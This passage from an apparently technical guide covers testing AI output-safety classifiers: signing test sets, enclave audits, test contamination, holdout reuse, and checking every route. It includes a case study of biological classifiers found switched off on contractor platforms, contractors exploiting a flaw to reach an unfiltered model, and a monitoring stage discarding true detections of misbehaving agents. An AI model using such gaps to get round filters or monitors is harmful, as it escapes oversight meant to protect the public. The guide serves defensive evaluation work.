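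OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* illustrates the problem with a person's age. If the age is between 18 and 100, an attacker needs to try only 83 values. Labels are even easier to guess, because if an item comes from a public dataset and its label is either "violating" or "permitted", an attacker needs only two attempts to find which one the operator chose.

The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. IETF's *RFC 9901*, a standard for disclosing selected parts of a signed record, specifies hashing a salt together with each value. OpenWallet Foundation's guide to the standard calls for at least 128 random bits and a new salt every time. With 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, even if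 the attacker had already guessed the text.

Salts also let the operator prove that individual items belong to the signed set while keeping the others secret. For example, an auditor can pick 50 of the published hashes at random. The operator then hands over those 50 items with their salts, and the auditor recomputes the hashes to check that they match.

An operator that does not need this can publish only a root hash computed from all the files. An attacker would then have to guess the whole set at once, which is practically impossible unless they already know nearly all of it. Adding a random line to each file prevents the attack even in that case. The disadvantage is that outsiders can see that the set has changed but not how many items changed. The sample manifest, which has one hash per file, is a compromise. The operator can keep the manifest internal and publish only the manifest's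 hash.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

An operator can sign a folder of test items with an existing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced in June 2025. Maruseac and colleagues at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA explain that an OMS signature is a separate file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. Signing doesn't change the files in the bundle. The format works for test items because a bundle can include datasets, as well as model weights and configuration files.

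Sigstore's free library implements the format. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the version released on 10 October 2025, which CERN's copy of the Python package index still listed as the latest in May 2026. The signed statements use version 1.0 of the format. The package index classifies the library as alpha software, although Sigstore called version 1.0 its first stable release. With a key pair, signing and verifying take one command each:

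```
model_signing sign key chat-app-tests-v3 \
    --private_key key.priv --signature v3.sig

model_signing verify key chat-app-tests-v3 \
    --signature v3.sig --public_key key.pub
```

The signer can also keep the private key on a hardware device, or sign without a long-lived key. In the keyless method, the signer logs in with an account at a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and gets a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signature in its public log. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign, so the operator has to monitor the log.

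The library's signed statement has no ready-made field for a policy version or for counts by category, because Sigstore planned to add descriptive information later. The simplest solution is to save the operator's own manifest in the folder, where the library hashes and signs it like any other file. The two commands also don't check whether a newer version of the set exists, so the test program has to do that. Since version 1.1.0, the command-line tool has had an option to ignore unsigned files in the folder, which the operator should leave off for the reason given above.

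Developers already use the format for models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signed models under the uploader's identity during upload. OpenSSF suggests that dataset hosts could do the same.

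None of these documents names a developer that publicly signs the test sets for its safety filters. This is weak evidence that nobody does, since the documents are mainly about models and a company could sign its test sets without announcing it. Signing them would be a sensible extension of existing practice.

### Attestable Audits

Signatures work less well when the two sides of a test don't trust each other. An outside auditor may want to test a supplier's classifier, but the supplier won't hand over the model in case it leaks, and the auditor won't hand over the test items in case the supplier trains on them. If either side runs the test alone, the other has to trust the result.

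Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. The protocol works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a known software image and creates a key pair. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the image and the new public key.
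2. The supplier and the auditor check the attestation. The supplier then sends the model, and the auditor sends the test code and data, all encrypted for that enclave.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall result.
4. It publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the test code and the data. It then shuts down.
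5. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audit.

With ordinary signed results, a supplier could test one classifier and deploy another. The last step addresses this weakness. For an output filter, the test code would have to return counts for every category rather than one overall figure.

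The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). The rates of toxic output were nearly the same, at 2.4% (12 responses) and 2.6% (13 responses). Compression could also change a classifier's recall, so the operator should test the compressed version only if it deploys that version.

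The prototype was slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (CPU) | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave was roughly 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues give a cost ratio of 21.7 to GPU inference, but in their figures this is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

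The researchers expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves. A classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also generates far fewer tokens than a chatbot, so the delay may be tolerable for a test that runs once per version.

Both sides must trust the hardware maker, which is AWS in the prototype, because its key signs the attestations. Researchers have also broken the protection of several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from more than one maker, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it puts the model and the test items in more enclaves, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both.

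Anyone who builds on the design also has to fill in some details. The paper says the attestation ties the result to the model and the test, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, not the result. The protocols also lack protection against replaying old messages, which a real system would need. The researchers do not consider attackers who block communication, so a supplier that controls the enclave's network connection might be able to stop a bad result from reaching the log and run the audit again.

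## Keeping the test set unseen and up to date

The chat app's test set can be complete and correctly signed and still give a false result, because test items sometimes end up in the classifier's training data. Even if they don't, the score becomes unreliable when developers compare many versions of the classifier on the test set and keep the one that does best.

### Test items in the training data

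Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found 899 of the 900 items of a public test set, PL-Guard, in the training data of their own Polish safety classifier. They had included the test files as an ordinary data source, and noticed only when they checked each benchmark for matching text. On PL-Guard, the classifier had an F1 of 0.997 (out of 1) for unsafe content and wrongly flagged 1% of safe text. The team discarded these results as the product of memorisation. On four other public sets, after they removed all exact matches, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. Those sets also define harm differently, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

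Outsiders rarely have such good evidence. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-attack detector scored a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the overlap alone does not prove that the detector's developers trained on those items.

A private test set can also leak into the training data. Suppose the chat app's classifier misses eight of 80 threats, and an engineer adds those eight to the training data. The next version catches all 80, but it may have learned only those eight messages and still miss other veiled threats. The engineer should instead train on new examples of the same kind. If the operator moves test items into training, it has to replace them in the test set.

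### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a supplier offers several versions of a classifier, all with a true recall of 90% for threats. The operator tests them on the same 80 threats. Each version misses eight on average, but some miss fewer by luck, and the operator picks the one with the fewest misses:

| Versions compared | Misses by the "best" version, on average | Its measured recall | Its true recall |
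|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 94% | 90% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 96% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 97% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the versions make independent mistakes. Versions of the same classifier usually miss many of the same items, which makes the exaggeration smaller. A larger test set also reduces it. With 800 threats, the best of 20 versions would have a measured recall of about 92%.

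The operator loses nothing by choosing this way, since the winner is as good as the others. But publishing 96% would be a mistake. To get an unbiased figure, the operator has to test the winner on items that weren't used to choose it.

Górski and colleagues chose their model using a benchmark of 520 Polish prompts, and they warn that this biases its score on that benchmark. Their first comparison with Bielik Guard, an existing Polish classifier, was also distorted because they tuned only their own model's thresholds on part of the benchmark. Their model's average F1 across five categories was 0.699 on the rest, against a published 0.619 for Bielik Guard at its default threshold. When they tuned both classifiers on the same items, Bielik Guard led by 0.782 to 0.712. Some categories had so few examples that neither lead is reliable.

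The exaggeration can be much larger when developers use test results to build the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 items. Each item had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could expect to be right more than half the time. They used half the items for training and half as the holdout. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that happened to correlate with the labels in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout and about 50% of the time on fresh items.

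### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which limits how much developers can learn from each test. A program keeps the holdout hidden and answers each query, such as "What is the recall of version 4.3?", as follows:

1. It calculates the figure on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a set tolerance, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training figure.
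3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is four points, and version 4.3 has a recall of 93% on the training set and 91% on the holdout. The program returns 93%, so the developers learn only that the two figures are close. If version 4.4 has a recall of 99% on the training set and 88% on the holdout, the program might return 88.6%. The developers learn that the version has overfitted, but the noise makes it hard to work out which items it missed.

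In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. But its answers can be wrong by about the tolerance, as with the 93% for version 4.3. A classifier that has memorised its training data would also use up the budget quickly, because nearly every query would show a large difference between the training and test sets. The proof doesn't require the first figure to come from the training set, so the operator could use its tuning data instead.

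A set of 80 threats is too small for the mathematical guarantee. Suppose developers make 100 queries, fewer than ten of which overfit, and the operator wants every answer to be within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. The proof's formula then requires about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their simulation worked with looser settings and 10,000 items. An operator with a small set can still follow the principle of giving developers only as much information as they need. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that gives only yes-or-no answers. The chat app's test program could likewise report only whether a version's recall is at least 90%.

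### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many versions and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The leaderboard updates a team's score only if a new version beats it by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so teams can't learn from small, lucky improvements.

The margin can be fixed, or the program can calculate it from the items on which the two versions differ. The calculated margin is s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' errors. Suppose the best version so far misses 8 of 80 threats, a recall of 90%. A new version catches three of those eight but misses two that the old one caught, so it misses seven. Recall improves by 1.25 points, which is less than the margin of 2.8, so the program publishes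 90% again. If the new version instead catches five of the eight and misses one that the old one caught, recall improves by five points. That is more than the margin, now 3.0, so the program publishes 95%.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. The simulated attacker submitted random answers, kept those that scored better than 50% on 4,000 hidden labels and combined them by majority vote. With ordinary scoring, the combined answers appeared much better than chance, but they did no better than chance on 8,000 other items. With the Ladder, the exaggeration was small.

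For a safety filter, the Ladder's main drawback is that it never reports a drop in score. If a supplier's update lowered recall from 90% to 70%, the Ladder would still return 90%. The operator can use it to choose between candidate versions, but needs an ordinary measurement of recall before each release. All developers should also share one stored best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of separate accounts.

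Repeated testing does not always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little in 1,785 submissions to a real competition, scored on 3,600 items. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are unknowingly following the Ladder. Either method is worth considering for a team that tests every night, but probably unnecessary for an operator who tests four releases a year.

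### What a drop on new items can mean

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

With 145 items, the margin of error is about 8.2 points either way. Qwen3Guard's fall is far too large to be luck, but Granite's is within the margin. The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public ones and only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that flagged everything would be 62% accurate on the public set and 93% accurate on the new one, so accuracy is a poor way to compare them. Young's totals allow a rough calculation of recall:

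| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard missed far more harmful prompts in the new set, but Granite may not have got worse, because the smaller share of harmless prompts could explain its fall in accuracy.

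Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. Most public prompts were openly harmful, while many of the new ones were less explicit, and a classifier that had never seen either set might do worse on the less explicit prompts. Young also notes that a study's authors may favour prompts they expect to succeed.

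Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and says Granite may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But a small gap in accuracy between familiar and new prompts is not enough, since a model that misses half of the harmful prompts in both groups has no gap. Granite also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts.

To test for contamination, an operator needs unexposed items that otherwise match the exposed ones. The easiest way to get them is to collect all the items together, divide them at random and keep one part hidden. If recall later differs between the parts by more than chance allows, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the cause.

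### Practical controls

An operator can do this by dividing its items into three parts. The numbers below are for threats and assume that the operator has collected 810 of them:

| Part | Threats | Who can read the items | When the operator uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | 40 | Anyone, if the content is safe to publish | At any time |
| Private test set | 385 | Approvers and labellers | Before each release |
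| Reserve | 385 | Approvers and labellers | Once a year, or after a suspicious result |

The practice set lets developers check that their software works and see what kinds of items to expect, but nobody should quote a recall figure from it. The Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt studied had a similar split, with 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and another 8,400 for the final ranking. Kaggle also limited how often teams could submit and how precisely it reported their scores.

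If recall is 95% on the private test set and 90% on the reserve, and each contains 385 threats, the operator should suspect overfitting or a leak, because chance would rarely produce such a gap. Chance could easily produce it if each set had only 80 threats. People learn something about the reserve each time the operator opens it, so the operator should refill it with new items from time to time.

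Developers should get counts for each category but not the items or their individual scores. When they need examples of misses, an approver can write items similar to the missed ones. Access is harder to limit if the operator rents its classifier, because every test sends the items to the supplier. The contract should forbid the supplier from storing the items or training on them.

The query log records who ran each test, along with the signed, numbered results described in the previous section. It should include tests of abandoned versions, so that a reader who sees a score of 96% can tell whether the operator compared two versions or 50.

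A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the operator puts in every test file. Before each training run, software searches the training data for the string and stops the run if it finds a match. The marker belongs in a separate field that the classifier never receives, since it could otherwise affect the scores. The search will miss test items copied without the marker, so the operator still needs the checks for duplicates and paraphrases. The operator should also keep a list of every training source. Seeing "PL-Guard test" on such a list would have alerted Górski and colleagues before they trained anything.

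### When the policy changes

A test set that nobody has seen still goes out of date, for example when the filter's rules change. In August 2026, Anthropic revised the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 to allow everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, which the launch classifier usually blocked. The revised classifier should still block harmful requests and dual-use ones, which include work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

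Suppose a developer had built a test set under the launch rules, with 400 biology questions labelled "block". Half are harmful or dual-use, and half are everyday health questions. With invented results, the two classifiers might compare like this:

| Reference labels | Launch classifier | Revised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rules: block all 400 | Misses 4 of 400 (1%) | Misses 190 of 400 (47.5%) |
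| Revised rules: block 200, allow 200 | Misses 2 of 200 (1%); wrongly flags 198 of 200 (99%) | Misses 10 of 200 (5%); wrongly flags 20 of 200 (10%) |

With the old labels, the revised classifier appears to miss nearly half of all violations, but 180 of its 190 apparent misses are health questions that it should now allow. The miss rate for harmful and dual-use questions has risen from 1% to 5%, a real problem that the developer can see only after relabelling.

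Relabelling is easier if each label records what kind of content the item contains, separately from what the filter should do with it. Anthropic's groups are clearly harmful content, dual-use content, the safety margin and clearly benign content. If the policy stops blocking the safety margin, the operator can change the required action for the whole group. If the definition of a group changes, people have to reread the items near the boundary. As with the original labels, they should do this without seeing the classifier's outputs.

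Correcting labels can change the miss rate even when the policy stays the same. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examined 1,420 of its guard model's benchmark errors and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes. The recheck covered only errors, so it could only lower the miss rate.

### When the model behind the app changes

If the chat app switches to a different language model, the responses may become longer, more polite or less direct. The old test set then measures how well the classifier handles text that the app no longer produces. Users' messages change too, so the test set also needs samples of live traffic.

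A change of style alone can lower a classifier's scores. Górski and colleagues trained an early version of their classifier mostly on statements, then tested it on prompts written as instructions. Self-harm items scored an average of 0.81 on data like the training data and 0.27 on the new prompts. The classifier still ranked most self-harm items above the others, but a threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed many of them. The test used prompts, so the effect on responses could differ.

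The operator should therefore add responses from the new model to the test set before the model goes live, and label them under the current policy. It can retire some of the old responses at the same time. If the app still uses the old model for some customers, the operator should keep responses from both models and report recall for each model.

### Running old and new versions side by side

Suppose version 4 of the test set has 120 threats, more of them veiled than in version 3. The supplier releases classifier 4.3 in the same week. The operator runs both classifiers on both sets:

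| | Test set version 3 | Test set version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 4.2 | 72/80 = 90.0% | 96/120 = 80.0% |
| Classifier 4.3 | 74/80 = 92.5% | 99/120 = 82.5% |

Both classifiers have recall ten points lower on the new set, version 4, than on the old one, so the new set is harder. Classifier 4.3 catches two more threats than 4.2 on one set and three more on the other. These differences are too small to prove that 4.3 is better, but nothing in the table suggests that it is worse. An operator who ran only the old classifier on the old set and the new classifier on the new set would see recall fall from 90.0% to 82.5% and might reject the update.

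The choice of test can affect results much more than this. Górski and colleagues ran one classifier on four public sets without changing it or its thresholds. Its false-positive rate ranged from 10.2% to 85.5%, largely because the sets defined acceptable text differently.

If the policy has also changed, the operator should first relabel version 3 under the new policy and save the result as a separate version. Otherwise the comparison would mix a change in the rules with a change in difficulty. The operator can also keep some items in both sets, if their labels haven't changed, and report recall on those separately. It should replace some of these shared items at each update, because developers have had the most chances to learn from them.

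The operator has to run this comparison while the old classifier is still available. Suppliers withdraw old models, and the operator can't tell from saved version 3 scores how the old classifier would have done on the new items. The operator should publish both figures for the changeover date and start a new line on the chart, so that readers don't mistake the drop from 90% to 80% for a failure of classifier 4.2.

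## Rerunning the test on every route that users reach

Suppliers update classifiers, engineers edit settings and new apps start using old models, so a recall figure measured in September may be wrong by October. The operator therefore reruns the test after every change to the filter. Running the test items through the classifier alone shows whether it still recognises forbidden content, but not whether every app still sends its responses to the classifier, so the operator also has to test each route through which output reaches users.

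### What a rerun can detect

If the test set hasn't changed, a drop in the score larger than random variation points to a change in the filter. A rerun can't detect a change in what users write. Suppose users of the chat app start to write "I'll send flowers" as a threat, meaning flowers for a funeral. An older test set contains no such item, so measured recall for threats stays at 90% while the filter misses a growing number of real threats. The operator has to sample live traffic to find those misses.

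An unchanged filter can give different verdicts on the same item. A classifier that answers in words may choose them partly at random unless the operator turns this off, and even a fixed model can give slightly different scores when a server processes several requests together. The operator can measure the effect by running the test five times on the unchanged filter and counting the items whose verdict varies.

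Comparing verdicts item by item can expose changes that leave the total the same. Suppose the classifier misses 39 of 385 threats both before and after an update, so its recall stays at 90%. If only 25 of the missed threats are the same, the update has created 14 new misses and fixed 14 old ones. If repeated runs normally change one or two verdicts, 28 changes are a clear sign that the filter behaves differently. The 14 new misses may also have something in common, such as a language.

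### Changes that cause misses

Many changes to a filter have nothing to do with how well the classifier was trained:

| Change | Example | Would a test of the classifier alone find it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The supplier's update recognises fewer veiled threats | Yes |
| Compression | A smaller, cheaper copy scores a threat at 0.29 instead of 0.31, just below the threshold of 0.3 | Yes, if the test uses the compressed copy |
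| Altered threshold | An engineer raises the threshold for threats from 0.3 to 0.8 | Only if the test uses the live settings |
| Altered policy text | An edit to the classifier's prompt drops the words "including veiled ones" | Only if the test uses the live prompt |
| Shorter input limit | The classifier no longer receives the last page of a long letter | Only if the test applies the same limit and includes long items |
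| Misread answer | The classifier now answers "Unsafe", but the software looks for "unsafe" | Only if the test uses the live software |
| Time-out | The classifier answers too late, and the app shows the response anyway | Rarely, because tests often run on a quiet server |
| Missing call | One route never sends its responses to the classifier | No |

You can often identify the cause from the pattern of new misses. Software that looks for "safe" anywhere in the filter's answer also finds it in "unsafe" and lets everything through, so recall falls to zero in every category. A shorter input limit causes new misses only in long responses. Raising the threshold for one category causes new misses only in that category.

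A classifier can also do well in tests while a later step discards some of its correct detections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's monitoring of its staff's AI agents. In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the first stage of this monitoring mostly did very well in tests. A second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. This system looks for misbehaving agents rather than forbidden text, but the same can happen in an output filter. If a classifier catches 95% of threats and a later step discards 55% of those detections, the whole filter catches only 43% of threats.

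### When the classifier does not answer

An operator has to decide in advance what happens when the classifier crashes or takes too long. The filter can "fail open" and let the response through, as Microsoft's does when it is down, or "fail closed" and block it.

If a filter fails open, its effective recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of responses it checks in time. If the classifier's recall is 90% and 2% of checks time out, the filter catches 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%, of violations. If 20% time out on a busy evening, it catches 72%. This assumes time-outs are equally likely for all responses. Long responses usually take longer to check, so the filter may miss more of the violations in them.

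Failing closed avoids these misses but can block many harmless responses. At a time-out rate of 2%, the chat app would block 20,000 of every million responses. If threats make up 0.05% of responses, about ten of the blocked ones would be threats. That is roughly 2,000 needless refusals per threat stopped, while the operator's limit when it chose its thresholds was 500. Retrying the check may be better. If the second attempt succeeds nine times in ten, only about 2,000 responses per million remain unchecked, including one threat, which is few enough for the operator to block.

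The operator should test this behaviour by switching off the classifier in a copy of the app and sending a few test items. It should then repeat the test with a classifier that answers very slowly, because software that handles a crash correctly sometimes mishandles a delay.

### Sending test items through the live app

The only way to find a missing filter call is to send known violations along the same path as users' responses. The following procedure is a recommendation.

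1. **List the routes.** The chat app's list might include the phone app, the website, the interface for developers, staff accounts and the platform where contractors rate responses. Streamed and complete answers need separate entries if different software handles them.
2. **Choose items that are safe to inject.** A threat to an invented person, shown only to a test account, harms nobody if the filter misses it. For weapons, the operator can use text that the classifier flags but that contains no working instructions. Items from the private test set should stay out of the live app, because its logs might later become training data.
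3. **Write down the expected result.** For each item and route, this is the action the filter should take and the log entry it should create.
4. **Send the items through ordinary accounts.** The test program keeps its own list of request numbers so that people can identify the test items later. The requests themselves carry no label that the filter can read, since such a label might switch off the very check that the operator wants to test.
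5. **Check both the action and the log.**
6. **Remove the test items from user statistics.** On a route with 1,000 responses a day and eight flags, 20 flagged test items would raise the flag rate from 0.8% to 2.7%.

An output filter checks what the model writes, so getting a chosen text to it takes some work. The test account can ask the model to repeat a threat word for word, but the model may refuse or soften it. It is more reliable to replace the model's response with the test item just before the filter. The operator should restrict this feature to test accounts. It should also still send some ordinary requests, because the replacement bypasses the earlier steps.

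A few items per route are enough to check whether the classifier runs at all. If it catches 90% of violating items and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all five in a batch is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The operator still needs the full set to detect a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, because five items are too few. At least one item should score just above the threshold. If somebody raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, the classifier would still flag an explicit threat that scores 0.95 but would miss one that scores 0.35. The batch also needs a few permitted items, because a route that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

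Checking the log as well as the action helps to locate a fault:

| Blocked? | Log entry? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The filter works for this item |
| Yes | No | Logging failed, or the model refused and the filter had nothing to flag |
| No | Yes | The classifier flagged the item, but the filter did not act |
| No | No | The classifier missed the item or never ran |

In the last case, the operator runs the same item through the classifier alone. If the classifier flags it, the fault is in the route.

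### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model covered by the stricter safeguards described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These safeguards included classifiers meant to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic tested the classifiers before release with automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers.

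From then until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Together they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the workers, but Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even fairly unsophisticated attackers, and that a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026. The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

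The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that was active on the platforms' traffic. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no list of suspicious conversations, and the empty log looked the same as it would have if all the traffic had been harmless.

The filter's recall on this route was zero because the classifiers never checked the answers on those platforms. They might have recognised every dangerous answer if they had, and their recall in a laboratory test could have been the same in April 2026 as in May 2025.

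An average over all routes can hide such a gap. If a route without a working filter carries 2% of an operator's violations and the filter catches 90% of those on the other routes, overall recall is still 88.2%. The operator should report results by route as well as by category.

### The retrospective scan

After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan the old conversations for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the scan covered every human turn from the affected period. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says the scan was of retained transcripts, so it could not have covered any that Anthropic had deleted.

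Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same breakdown as The Next Web:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Short conversations make serious help with a biological weapon less likely, but they don't rule it out. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasoned that such help would take repeated conversations over weeks, but thezvi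 argues that somebody stuck on a particular problem might need only one conversation.

The red-teaming transcripts deserve more attention than they got. Anthropic says a malicious person could have used a red-teaming job as cover, but staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If none of those 30 was malicious, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for the malicious share, so more than 30 of the unread transcripts could still be malicious.

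The scan may also have missed harmful conversations, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports a miss rate. If Sonnet 5 read only what people typed, it could have overlooked a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. A developer that keeps records of its red-teaming could estimate the miss rate by checking how many of those conversations the scan flagged. For example, if the company had recorded 500 red-teaming conversations about biological weapons (an invented figure) and the scan flagged 378 of them, its recall would be about 76% on that kind of conversation.

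The case has had little outside scrutiny. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review but had not requested one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different section of that report for the evaluation organisation METR.

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk to low, and says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

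### Could a test have exposed the gap?

A tester could probably have exposed the gap in the first week by using an ordinary contractor account on the feedback platforms to send a few biological items that the classifiers normally block. This is an inference, not one of Anthropic's findings. None of the items would have been blocked or logged, which is the outcome in the last row of the table above. Sending the same items through the public interface would not have revealed the gap, because the fault affected only the feedback platforms.

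Red-teamers were already sending harmful biological prompts through this route, but apparently nobody noticed that the classifiers never triggered. The red-teamers may have assumed that the classifiers were off on purpose, since developers often test a model without its outer safeguards. A test therefore needs a written expected result, so that a tester who gets a dangerous answer can tell whether the filter has failed.

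The tester also needs a complete list of routes, and Anthropic's February report had left out the feedback platforms. An operator can check its list against the model server's own records by comparing the number of responses the server generated with the number the classifier checked:

| Route | Responses generated | Responses checked |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 4,000,000 | 3,998,000 |
| Website | 1,500,000 | 1,499,000 |
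| Contractor platform | 300,000 | 0 |

In these invented figures, the contractor platform stands out even if nobody has tested it. The classifier should record every check, including those that find nothing, because a low count of flags could mean either harmless traffic or a missing filter.

The comparison could also reveal routes that the operator never created. In a separate incident, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking responses. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. That key would not have been on any list of approved routes, but the model server would have recorded responses with no matching checks.

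Operators can also make such gaps less likely by giving every exemption from the filter a named owner and an expiry date, and by keeping logging on when blocking is turned off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes related controls that prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls can break too. Thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several model generations before anyone noticed. Sending a known transcript through those filters before each training run would probably have revealed the fault.

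## Estimating misses in live traffic

The operator also has to look for misses in live traffic, where they are very rare. Suppose an app produces 10 million responses a day, 1 in 10,000 violates the policy, and the filter's recall is 90%. Of the 1,000 violations a day, the filter catches 900 and misses 100. Nearly 10 million responses get no flag, so about 1 in 100,000 of them is a miss.

If people read 10,000 random unflagged responses, they will find no misses about nine times in ten. Finding none is weak evidence of the filter's accuracy because, by the rule of three, misses could still make up as much as 0.03% of unflagged responses, or 3,000 a day. If the filter caught 900 violations and missed 3,000, its recall would be 23%. To find 30 misses by random reading, people would have to read about 3 million responses.

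An operator can count the violations a filter caught by reviewing the flagged responses, but calculating recall also requires an estimate of the violations it missed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes the same calculation for social media, where a platform divides the number of violations it acted on by an estimate of all violations.

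### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold than among responses with very low scores, so people find more of them by reading mostly high-scoring responses. In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.5, the filter flags 10,000 responses (900 of them real violations), and people have time to read 10,000 of the rest:

| Score | Unflagged responses | Read | Chance of selection | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
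|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
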